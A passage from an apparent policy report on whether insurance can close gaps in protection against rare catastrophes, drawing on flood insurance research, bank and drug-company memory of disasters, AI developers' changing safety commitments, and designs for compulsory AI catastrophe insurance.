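For each community, Gallagher compared the number of policies per resident in the years around a flood with the number in the year just before it. The calculation removes lasting differences between communities, such as how much of a town lies near a river, and anything that affected a whole state in a given year. The remaining difference is the effect of the flood, as long as the year in which a flood occurs is random.

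Take-up of flood insurance was flat in the years before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood, peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level, and then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. In a town with 200 policies, the number would have risen to about 218 and then fallen back, so even a flood in their own town persuaded few uninsured households to buy insurance.

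Prices can't explain this, because the program sets its rates nationally and doesn't charge a town more after a flood. Take-up also rose by about the same amount after less costly floods as after more costly ones, and it rose and fell again after another flood hit the same community.

Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their flood insurance by about 3%, a third of the response in flooded communities. Distance from the flood made no difference within a market, even though some markets, like the one around Minneapolis, stretch for more than 400 miles. Local stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods in years when one struck their market. Viewers reacted at least as much when the flooded county had a different flood history from their own, which is what availability predicts and suggests that they weren't assessing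 local risk carefully.

### Who lets the policy lapse

Gallagher had only yearly totals for each community, which don't show who dropped a policy. In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) followed individual policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that the median new policy lasted only two to four years.

| Time since purchase | Still insured, bought in 2001 | Still insured, bought in 2003 | Still insured, bought in 2006 |
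|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73% | 77% | 73% |
| 2 years | 49% | 65% | 59% |
| 3 years | 39% | 57% | 48% |
| 5 years | 29% | 44% | – |
| 8 years | 20% | – | – |

The 2006 buyers bought their policies after Hurricane Katrina, when new policy sales jumped from 849,000 to 1.3 million. They dropped their coverage somewhat faster than the 2003 buyers had.

Some of these people had moved, which ends the policy. But the median American household had been in its home for five or six years, so moving explains only part of the decline in coverage. Small claims in the first year made people keep their insurance longer, perhaps because they felt it had paid off. After very large claims, people were more likely to drop it. Some had probably left a ruined house, and others may have thought a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first.

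A common explanation for the rest is that people see insurance as an investment and drop it when it pays nothing. *Insurance Decision-Making for Rare Events* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2015) tested this in the hurricane experiment mentioned earlier. In each of ten periods, 1,346 adults in Florida decided whether to insure an imaginary house against a constant 4% chance of $50,000 in damage.

Uninsured people were more likely to buy insurance after a hurricane hit them, but insured people rarely dropped it after a quiet period. Among uninsured people hit in the eighth period, 37% bought insurance for the next period, compared with 22% of those the hurricane missed. Only 5.6% of insured people dropped their cover after a quiet second period and 3.7% after a quiet eighth, about the same as among people who had just collected on a claim. In *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, Kunreuther, Botzen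 and colleagues suggest that the few who quit after several quiet periods felt they had wasted their premiums.

If 5.6% of policyholders quit each year, 79% would still have insurance after four years. In the real program, only between a third and a half of new buyers still had it by then. The experiment left out much of what might make people quit, including real bills, house moves and years to stop thinking about hurricanes. It also reminded participants of the exact odds. Disappointment over unused premiums therefore looks like a weak explanation for quitting by itself, and fading memory is still a possible one.

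### A model of learning and forgetting

Gallagher uses a standard model of how people learn from experience. Someone begins with a belief about the yearly chance of a flood, watches for *t* years and sees *S* floods. The new estimate of the chance is

(*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*)

The numbers *α* and *β* describe the starting belief, as if the person had already watched for *α* + *β* years and seen *α* floods. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 99, the starting belief is one flood in 100 years, or 1% a year.

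Suppose ten years pass with one flood, in the tenth year. With full memory, the estimate becomes 2/110, or 1.82%. If ten quiet years follow, it falls to 2/120, or 1.67%.

To account for forgetting, the model counts each past year only *δ* times as much as the year after it. It replaces *S* with *S*′, the sum of *δ*^(*t*−*s*) over every year *s* that had a flood, and *t* with *t*′, the sum of the same weights over all years. If *δ* is 0.8, a flood counts as 1 in the year it happens, 0.8 a year later and 0.64 the year after that. Ten years of observation count as only about 4.5 years.

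| Time | Estimate with full memory | Estimate if each year counts 0.8 as much as the next |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the flood | 0.92% | 0.96% |
| Just after the flood | 1.82% | 1.91% |
| Ten quiet years later | 1.67% | 1.06% |

Suppose a flood would cost each of two homeowners $100,000, and each buys insurance whenever their expected annual loss is higher than the $1,500 premium. Both buy it after a flood. The forgetful homeowner drops the policy after three quiet years, while the one with full memory still has it ten years after the flood, when their expected annual loss is $1,670.

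The immediate jump is about the same for both owners because this history contains only one flood. Most American towns have longer records. In a town with 50 years of records that had five floods more than 20 years ago and another this year, the latest flood raises the estimate of an owner with full memory from 4.0% to 4.7%. The forgetful owner no longer remembers the old floods and goes from about 1% to nearly 2%. Forgetting therefore makes the estimate rise more after a flood and fall faster afterward, and the owner underestimates the risk the whole time.

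Gallagher tested both versions against 50 years of flood records. The full-memory version couldn't match both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of the decline, and the versions that fit best always discounted older floods. But the pattern could also arise without anyone forgetting, if people remember every flood since they arrived and know nothing about earlier ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Take-up fell back faster in towns with growing populations, but counties with many newcomers didn't react more strongly to a flood.

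Some decline in protection is rational. Even the owner who remembers every flood lowers their estimate of the risk during quiet years, because those years are evidence that floods are rare. Discounting old evidence also makes sense if the danger is changing. But the floods Gallagher studied showed no sign of a changing risk, and hardly any official flood maps changed, so homeowners had little reason to treat a flood from 1970 as out of date. Looking up old floods takes effort, though, and an owner could sensibly decide not to, much as in the search-cost version of threshold neglect.

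### Policies that people had to buy

The decline may be due to federal aid rules rather than fading memory. Households that receive federal disaster aid have to hold flood insurance afterwards. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, studied flood insurance purchases in states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010. Purchases rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, and the effect was gone within three years. After accounting for the policies that aid recipients had to buy, Kousky found that voluntary purchases rose by only 1.5%, so most of the increase came from the aid requirement rather than from learning.

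This is a serious problem for the forgetting explanation, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. The dry communities in Gallagher's study lay outside the disaster counties, so their residents weren't buying insurance as a condition of aid, yet their take-up rose and fell too. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) found that where flood insurance is voluntary, take-up rose 7% the year after a flood disaster, but the increase disappeared within five years.

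In *Social Learning about Climate Risks*, Xu and Box-Couillard (2022) also dispute that the voluntary response is small. They used Facebook friendships to measure how closely each US county was connected to the places that Hurricanes Harvey and Irma flooded in 2017. Flood insurance take-up rose more in better-connected counties, and they estimate that these ties led to 81,000 extra policies in counties that had stayed dry. The average increase was only 1.8% because the policies were spread over so many counties.

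In *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, Petkov and Ortega (2024) studied who kept their insurance after Hurricane Sandy flooded New York City in 2012. They compared the official high-risk flood zone with the area up to 250 meters outside it. Sandy flooded 87% of the buildings inside the zone and 32% of those just outside.

Inside the zone, the number of policies rose by almost half in 2013, but the increase was gone by the fourth year. Special low-cost policies that aid recipients had to keep for three years made up 50% to 70% of the increase. When these policies expired, most owners faced higher prices for ordinary cover and went without.

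Just outside the zone, policies rose by about 85%, and the increase was still there when the data ended in 2021, nine years after the storm. Nobody had required these owners to buy insurance. If people forget floods within a few years, this increase should have faded as well.

The learning model can explain the difference without any forgetting. Owners inside the zone already knew they were at risk, so they learned little from one more flood. Owners outside may have had only a vague idea that they were safe. Suppose their starting belief was also 1%, but rested on the equivalent of ten years' evidence instead of 100 (*α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9). Ten years ending in a flood would raise their estimate to 5.5%, and after ten more quiet years it would still be 3.7%. People who learn something new from a flood can therefore stay worried for a long time.

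However, price may matter as much as learning. Owners outside the zone could buy policies for around $400 a year, and these policies made up nearly all of the increase there. It is hard to separate the effect of price from that of learning without data on owners inside the zone who could renew at a similar price. The same problem arises with terrorism insurance, because take-up rose as prices fell. Quiet years evidently don't make people drop their cover if it is cheap enough and they have a reason to think the danger is still there.

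### Drug companies and banks

Writing down the lessons of a disaster should help an organization remember them. The resulting rules are useful only if its managers still want to spend money on following them.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, a 2015 paper by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, argues that companies alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. The idea came from NASA's loss of the shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, and the researchers then tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

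After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. These effects weakened over time, which the researchers blame on staff turnover, new leaders, reorganizations, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors. Polidoro says no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals.

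This evidence from drug companies is more relevant to AI than the evidence from flood insurance, because it concerns companies and safeguards. It doesn't prove that the companies forgot the danger. Testing may have fallen because a company had finished extra trials that a regulator demanded after a drug went wrong, or because it had fixed the problem and had good reason to return to developing drugs.

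Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, propose that banks lend more carelessly the longer it has been since their last wave of bad loans. They suggest this happens because staff who lived through the losses leave or get promoted, their replacements have never seen a loan portfolio collapse, and those who stay get out of practice.

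Supervision gets worse at the same time. Banks judge their loan officers partly by how many of their loans go bad, and in good years so few do that a careless officer looks much like a careful one. Berger and Udell found support for the idea in data on US banks from 1980 to 2000, using the number of years since each bank's loan losses had peaked. They compared each bank's behavior with its own past and, in some tests, controlled for whatever affected all banks in a given year.

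Other studies find that banks can stay cautious for decades after a crisis. *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?* (Bouwman and Malmendier, 2015) found that banks that had survived a dangerous shortage of capital tended to take less risk 10 to 25 years later. The study could include only survivors, which may already have been more cautious than the banks that failed.

NBER's *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis* (2011) reports that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in the crisis that began in 2007. Those banks apparently didn't change in the nine years between, which looks more like a lasting appetite for risk than a forgotten lesson.

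Whether a bank acts on the lessons of past crises may depend on who runs it. Yu's *Do bank CEOs learn from banking crises?* studies chief executives who had worked in states with many bank failures during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Their banks later took less risk and were more likely to survive the 2008 financial crisis. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* finds that, among 658 chief executives, those who had once worked at a troubled bank kept more capital in reserve. Recent bad experiences had more influence than old ones, and good experiences had none.

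### AI companies without a first disaster

The flood studies begin with a flood, the drug study with a serious error and the bank study with a wave of bad loans. AI has had no severe failure that might send developers rushing to buy insurance, so fading memory can't explain why they hold so little now. At most it predicts what they will do after a first disaster, and the owners just outside New York's flood zone are a reason not to assume that the reaction would be brief.

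Some bankers lived through the savings and loan crisis, but no managers at AI companies have lived through an AI catastrophe. AI companies are hard to supervise for the same reason banks are, because years without a disaster may reflect either good safety work or luck.

Developers may still draw too much comfort from quiet years, and the learning model shows why they shouldn't. A homeowner who discounts old floods is usually making a mistake, because the river hasn't changed. AI changes so fast that developers are right to discount old evidence, but they have to discount the quiet years too.

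If each year's experience is half as relevant as the next year's, even an endless quiet record is worth only two years of evidence. An estimate that starts at 1%, based on the equivalent of ten years' evidence, can then never fall below about 0.83%. With full memory, it would fall to 0.5% after ten quiet years. The model also holds the true chance constant, but a more capable system might well be more dangerous than the ones that caused no trouble.

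### Changes in published safety commitments

The safety promises AI developers have published since 2023 could fade. Concern about AI rose sharply that year, although no disaster had occurred, and the heads of three leading developers signed a statement on extinction risk. Their companies then published policies describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will use.

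In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that no longer commits it to pause even if its rivals don't. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025. Its revised policy lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it says it would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities the policy tracks.

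Some companies also strengthened their protections. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its policy covers, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own policy.

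Competition explains the changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments better than forgetting does. The promises they loosened were mostly those that could make a company fall behind, and both companies tied the change to what their rivals might do. Promises to publish reports and test for more dangers, which are much less of a burden than a pause, tended to grow. If quiet years were the main cause, commitments should have weakened more or less across the board, including the less burdensome ones.

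The timing also supports this, since developers were still aware of the danger. Anthropic decided that one of its models might help a weapon maker, and less than a year later it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI later shelved a model over safety concerns. Six companies then agreed to hire outside auditors by the same date, which put none of them at a disadvantage to the others, though government pressure probably also contributed to the agreement.

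Quiet years may still be part of the cause. A company would rather blame its competitors than admit to complacency, so its own explanation is weak evidence. The absence of a disaster also makes it easier to weaken a promise, because few customers or politicians will object. Haunschild and colleagues' theory combines the two causes, with constant pressure to compete that the memory of a serious error holds back for a while. On that view, AI companies have been under this pressure with no serious error of their own to remember.

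Some of the changes may be neither. Developers wrote the early policies before they knew how to test for many of the dangers, and some promises may have proved unworkable. Published policies are also an imperfect guide to spending, since a company can keep a strict policy and underfund the team supposed to carry it out.

If Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their promises because of competition, they should be willing to restore the stricter ones once their main rivals accept the same promises, even if nothing has gone wrong. If complacency was the cause, an agreement among rivals would change little, and the companies would restore them only after an accident.

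## Does compulsory insurance close the gap?

Compulsory insurance should keep people covered even after they forget the last disaster, and it takes the decision away from anyone who treats a small probability as zero. But buyers still have to find an insurer, and the law may require too little cover to make much difference. Governments have required insurance for homes in flood zones, Italian businesses and nuclear plants, with mixed results.

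### Flood insurance for homes with a mortgage

The US government began offering flood insurance in 1968, and few people bought it. In 1973 Congress made it compulsory for many homes. Federally regulated lenders may not give a mortgage on a house in an officially mapped zone with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year unless the house has flood insurance. The number of policies rose from about 300,000 at the end of 1973 to 1.2 million in 1977, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which now runs the program.

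A 2006 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that 75% to 80% of the single-family homes subject to this requirement had flood insurance, compared with about 20% of other homes in the same zones. The law explains only part of this gap, because people without a mortgage differ in other ways, such as being wealthy enough to rebuild without help. But the gap is much larger than the 9% rise in policies that Gallagher found after a flood. Kousky's study of hurricanes found that a similar requirement for people who received federal aid explained most of the increase in policies.

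Lenders enforce the rule, but not always well. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, FEMA found that 84% of affected homeowners in mapped zones had no flood insurance, and that 45% of those uninsured owners were breaking the rule. A bank that checks for a policy when it issues the loan may not notice if the owner later drops it. Since 1994, lenders have had to buy a policy for any owner who does this and bill them for it, but Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that policies bought after 2001 lasted about as long in high-risk zones as elsewhere. Not every lapse broke the law, because some owners had moved or paid off their mortgages.

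The required cover is also limited. The federal program pays at most $250,000 for damage to a house. Congress set that cap in 1994 and has not raised it, although building costs have risen a great deal since.

The National Flood Insurance Program improved safety through a separate rule that a town must adopt building standards for flood zones before its residents can buy the insurance. FEMA estimates that buildings that meet the standards suffer about 80% less flood damage a year. The insurance mandate gave towns a strong reason to adopt the standards, since a town that refused would make it hard for its residents to get a mortgage.

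The flood insurance mandate is a good way to counter inattention. It could work because the government had already solved the supply problem by providing the insurance itself.

### Italy's duty on businesses

Italy's budget law for 2024 applied the same idea to companies, requiring them to insure their land, buildings and equipment against earthquakes, floods and landslides. Large companies had to comply by March 2025, medium-sized ones by October 2025 and most small ones by the end of that year.

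The law also makes insurers sell the cover. An insurer that refuses can be fined €100,000 to €500,000. The state-owned company SACE can take on up to half of the risk. A business that refuses to buy cover isn't fined, but officials take its lack of insurance into account when they award public grants and subsidies, including disaster aid.

This penalty is well suited to countering charity hazard, because it gives a company that was counting on a rescue a reason to insure. It is less suited to countering inattention, because a manager who never thinks about earthquakes probably never thinks about earthquake aid either.

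Minimum coverage rules are loosest for the largest policies. For property insured for between €1 million and €30 million, the policy limit must be at least 70% of that amount, but above €30 million the company and its insurer can negotiate any limit. That is reasonable for factories because large manufacturers can usually judge their own needs. An AI mandate with a similar exemption would leave out the companies whose failures could do the most damage.

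### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

US nuclear plants have had to carry liability insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout notes that insurers offered the industry no cover until the government intervened.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, now provides the law's first layer of cover, $500 million for each site. If that runs out, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in all, up from about $13 billion before an inflation adjustment in 2023. The law caps the industry's liability there and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, probably with public money.

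In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The compulsory insurance worked, but it had little to pay for because the accident released little radiation. Insurers spent about $71 million on claims from the public and the lawsuits that followed. The cleanup cost around $1 billion, more than three times the plant's property insurance, and the owner also had to buy electricity to replace the reactor's output.

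By the end of 1979, plant owners had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. In 1980 they founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that paid for replacement electricity after an accident. A smaller mutual had covered damage to the plants themselves since 1973, and the two later merged. Nuclear Electric insures only members of the institute, so an owner that ignores the inspectors could lose its cover.

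Owners had been required to carry insurance for 22 years without creating an inspection body like this. One reason is that the mandate covered harm to third parties, while most of the cost of Three Mile Island fell on the plant's owner. Owners also had little financial stake in one another's safety, since in 1979 each would have owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at another plant, about a thirtieth of today's figure. After the accident, they saw that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, a position captured in the title of Joseph Rees's history of the period, *Hostages of Each Other*.

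Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. They deserve some of it, since American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is not an insurer, also worked to improve safety, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurance.

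The nuclear case is encouraging for AI because it shows that a mandate can create a specialist insurer where none existed. It is also worrying, since plant owners began to police one another only after an accident frightened them.

### When insurance makes companies safer

A mandate can create moral hazard, the carelessness that comes from being insured, by covering companies that used to bear their own losses. In the worked example, the $20 million safeguard saves $50 million a year for a company that pays for all the harm itself. If a law makes the company insure 80% of the loss, and the insurer can't tell whether it has the safeguard, the safeguard saves the company only $10 million a year, so the company stops paying for it.

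A company with only $10 billion to lose would decline the safeguard even without insurance. Insurance can't make that decision worse, and an insurer that required the safeguard as a condition of cover would improve it. Trout generalizes this into a theory that insurance reduces harm when companies already had too little reason to be careful and the insurer's efforts to make them more careful outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

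Insurers can make customers more careful by inspecting them, charging risky customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, requiring certain precautions for coverage, or rejecting claims from those who were grossly negligent. They can also pay for research, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests.

Evidence from another industry suggests that compulsory insurance prevents more accidents when its price depends on risk. US law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. Some states let them rely on a public fund that charged every owner the same, whatever the condition of their tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when one state closed its fund and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. Owners had to have cover both before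 and after the change, so the drop came from pricing by risk rather than from the requirement to insure.

Car insurance shows the danger that compulsory coverage will make people less careful. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and Allen notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied the states that adopted such laws between 1970 and 1998 and found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Insurers' crash tests and their campaign for airbags may well have prevented more deaths than the wider coverage caused, but those benefits came from insurers acting as an industry, not from watching individual drivers.

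An insurer can watch a handful of large companies much more closely than millions of drivers. Trout finds that specialist insurers are better at preventing losses than general ones, and that mutuals do particularly well because their customers keep the savings. An insurer also has more reason to study a danger in advance when one claim could ruin it. When claims are small and frequent, it can set a rough price and correct it as losses come in.

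Liability law matters too, because liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of their accidents unless the law holds them liable. If victims must prove negligence, an insurer can also save money by hiring better lawyers. Trout adds that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry might therefore bring its worst customers up to the usual standard but avoid research that would raise the standard for everyone. Under strict liability that standard doesn't matter, so the insurer saves money mainly by preventing harm.

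### Two designs for an AI mandate

Trout uses this theory to compare two possible mandates for AI. One is broad but shallow, and the other is narrow but deep.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
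| Exclusions | Widely allowed | Not allowed for harms such as weapons of mass destruction or failing infrastructure |
| Insurance from a company's own captive | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | A high rating |

The broad version would be easy to introduce, because several insurers would probably compete to sell the policies. Trout expects it to achieve little. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters, put little work into understanding the rest, and learn what to charge only as claims came in. Google and Microsoft could satisfy the law through their own captive insurers, so no outsider would inspect anything.

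The narrow version would force someone to study the catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, but it would be difficult to find an insurer. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. If an insurer charged 50% more than its expected loss, a price of 6% would mean that it expected to pay out in full about once in 25 years.

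Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear plant owners did. If they couldn't agree, the government would make insurance companies cover them together through a pool called a joint underwriting association. The pool would probably charge more, which would give developers a reason to form the mutual. Either way, one organization would be responsible for studying AI catastrophes. Developers could lend it engineers, and the law could require it to look regularly for new threats.

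There are good reasons to prefer the narrow mandate, but even $2 billion is small compared with the harm in the worked example. The table shows how much an insurer would expect to save each year if the developer adopted the $20 million safeguard, leaving out any saving on the capital the insurer must hold.

| Policy limit | Share of a $100 billion loss that it pays | Insurer's expected saving from the safeguard |
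|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | $50,000 a year |
| $2 billion | 2% | $1 million a year |
| $20 billion | 20% | $10 million a year |
| $40 billion | 40% | $20 million a year |

An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, just as a judgment-proof company's losses stop at its assets. With a $2 billion limit, the insurer would not pay for the safeguard itself, but it could require the developer to pay for it, because a developer that must have insurance can't go without coverage. A joint underwriting association might well do this. A mutual would find it harder, because its owners would be voting to spend $20 million each to save their insurer $1 million each. They might still vote for it if they feared that an accident at a rival would ruin all of them. Nuclear plant owners came to fear this only after Three Mile Island.

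Trout would probably reply that the exact limit matters less than these sums make it seem, because beyond a certain point, larger possible damages stop increasing safety efforts. On that view, the main benefit of compulsory insurance is that it would pay specialists to think about disasters that everyone else ignores. This is plausible if the main problem is inattention, but less convincing if developers have already studied the risk and found that most of the harm would fall on other people.

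Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover before granting a developer a license. Money would then be available when victims needed it, but bondholders don't inspect laboratories, so someone else would have to check the safeguards.

### The warning from cyber insurance

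In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer under any compulsory insurance scheme. They point to cyber insurers, who they say have largely failed to improve their customers' security in more than two decades.

Insurers lacked data from the start because companies had no duty to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. The data they did collect soon went out of date as attackers changed their methods, and the surge in ransomware took insurers by surprise.

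Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. Inspecting customers more closely risked losing them to less demanding competitors. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same premium as before.

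Insurers also did not know which precautions worked best, partly because of their own lawyers. After a cyberattack, the lawyers often kept investigators' findings out of written reports in case someone used them in court. This reduced the customer's liability but also stopped insurers from learning which defenses had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, where there is even less agreement on which safeguards work, except for dangers such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to study.

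Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers have learned from it. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to demand a few precautions, such as logins that need more than a password. Insurers can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant.

Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based on how widely a company uses its AI would still discourage it from expanding too fast, even if it didn't reward any particular safeguard. That is true, but such a premium works like a tax on AI use. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, which is a weak result for a policy meant to improve safety.

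The narrow mandate avoids some of the problems of cyber insurance. A single insurer can't lose customers to a less demanding rival, and with only a few developers to cover, it could inspect each one thoroughly. It would still have no loss record and little evidence of what prevents an AI catastrophe. Trout's best reply is that a government agency would lack the same information. This is a fair argument for letting insurers try, but not for relying on them alone, which Trout doesn't propose.

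Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report incidents and safeguards. Trout, on the other side of the debate, also supports reporting laws, and Trout and colleagues want to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, much as US securities rules do for cyberattacks. Such laws would give insurers better data and make it harder for lawyers to hide mistakes.

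### What the law required in December 2026

Three US states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
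| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California's law requires developers to describe their safeguards and follow their own framework, but largely lets them choose what the framework contains. A company can weaken its safeguards by rewriting its framework, if it publishes and explains the change. The law would therefore have made the loosened promises in the previous section more visible, but would not have prevented them. The Illinois audits go further because an outsider will check what the company does.

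Schwarcz and Wolff note that California caps its fine at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law also caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Either fine is far less than one year's spending on the $20 million safeguard. These laws will work mainly through publicity and through evidence that victims could later use in court.

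In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord adds voluntary promises, including the outside auditors and internal safety teams mentioned earlier. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic had already begun to do. A company that breaks these promises would be embarrassed, but the accord itself gives victims no new claim for damages.

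None of the three state laws requires developers to buy insurance against a catastrophe. Proposals to require it seem to have come mostly from researchers. The European Parliament suggested compulsory liability insurance for high-risk AI systems in 2020, but the European Commission left it out of the liability law it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Some narrower requirements exist. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means. That is enough for most car crashes, but it would cover only 0.005% of the harm in the worked example.

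In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five elements for a federal AI law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Insurance is not among them, but Amodei also took a position on liability. In *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, Sellers (2026) suggests that this position may matter most to insurers.

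*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei on liability. Amodei says that new rules should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. Developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Amodei also says liability is not enough on its own. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that the incentives it creates "do not line up" with safety.

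This position would usefully preserve developers' existing incentives, because a law that shielded developers would give both them and insurers less reason to prevent harm. But it would keep the negligence rule, so insurers could still save money by defending lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. It is also easy for Anthropic to take, since it would add no liability that the company doesn't already have.

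### Matching the rule to the problem

If companies ignore small probabilities, a mandate with modest coverage limits could help the businesses that use AI. A retailer facing a possible $2 million loss can already buy a policy that large, and the mandate would make it look for one. The flood mandate suggests that most businesses would comply if someone they depend on, such as a bank, checked every year. A mandate couldn't get leading developers the much larger policies they need, because nobody sells them.

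If developers neglect safety because they would not bear the loss, more insurance helps only if the insurer demands safeguards. Regulators can address the problem more directly by requiring safeguards and audits, since these requirements don't depend on how much the developer could lose. A regulator could require the $20 million safeguard, for example, but it would first need to know that the safeguard works, and Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators face much the same difficulty as insurers in judging this.

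If insurers won't sell coverage, requiring organizations to buy it makes the shortage worse unless the law also creates supply. The US government did this for floods by providing the insurance itself, and Italy does it by fining insurers that refuse. AI would need a mutual insurer, a mandatory pool or a public backstop. Without one of these, a strict mandate would stop AI development because developers couldn't buy the required insurance, an outcome Trout calls "a pyrrhic victory."

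If there is no shortfall, a mandate wastes money. At Trout's estimated prices, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected annual payout would be $20,000. A mutual could return most of the difference to its members, but an ordinary insurer would keep it. For a government that doesn't know whether there is a shortfall, incident reports and audits are a safer first step because they cost much less and would help it find out.

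## Do defaults and longer time frames raise protection?

Governments and insurers can also change how they present the decision while leaving it to the buyer. They can switch the default, which is what people get if they make no choice. They can describe a risk over many years instead of one, or sell policies that last longer than a year. These remedies cost much less than a mandate, and anyone can opt out. They address inattention, so they should do little for a company that has studied the risk and concluded that other people would bear the loss.

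### Cover that people have to refuse

*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) compared two states that had begun to let drivers choose between a full right to sue for pain and suffering after a car accident and a cheaper policy that limited that right. New Jersey gave drivers the limited right unless they asked for the full one, and Pennsylvania did the opposite. In New Jersey, 80% of drivers kept the limited right, while 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept the full right, according to *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2020).

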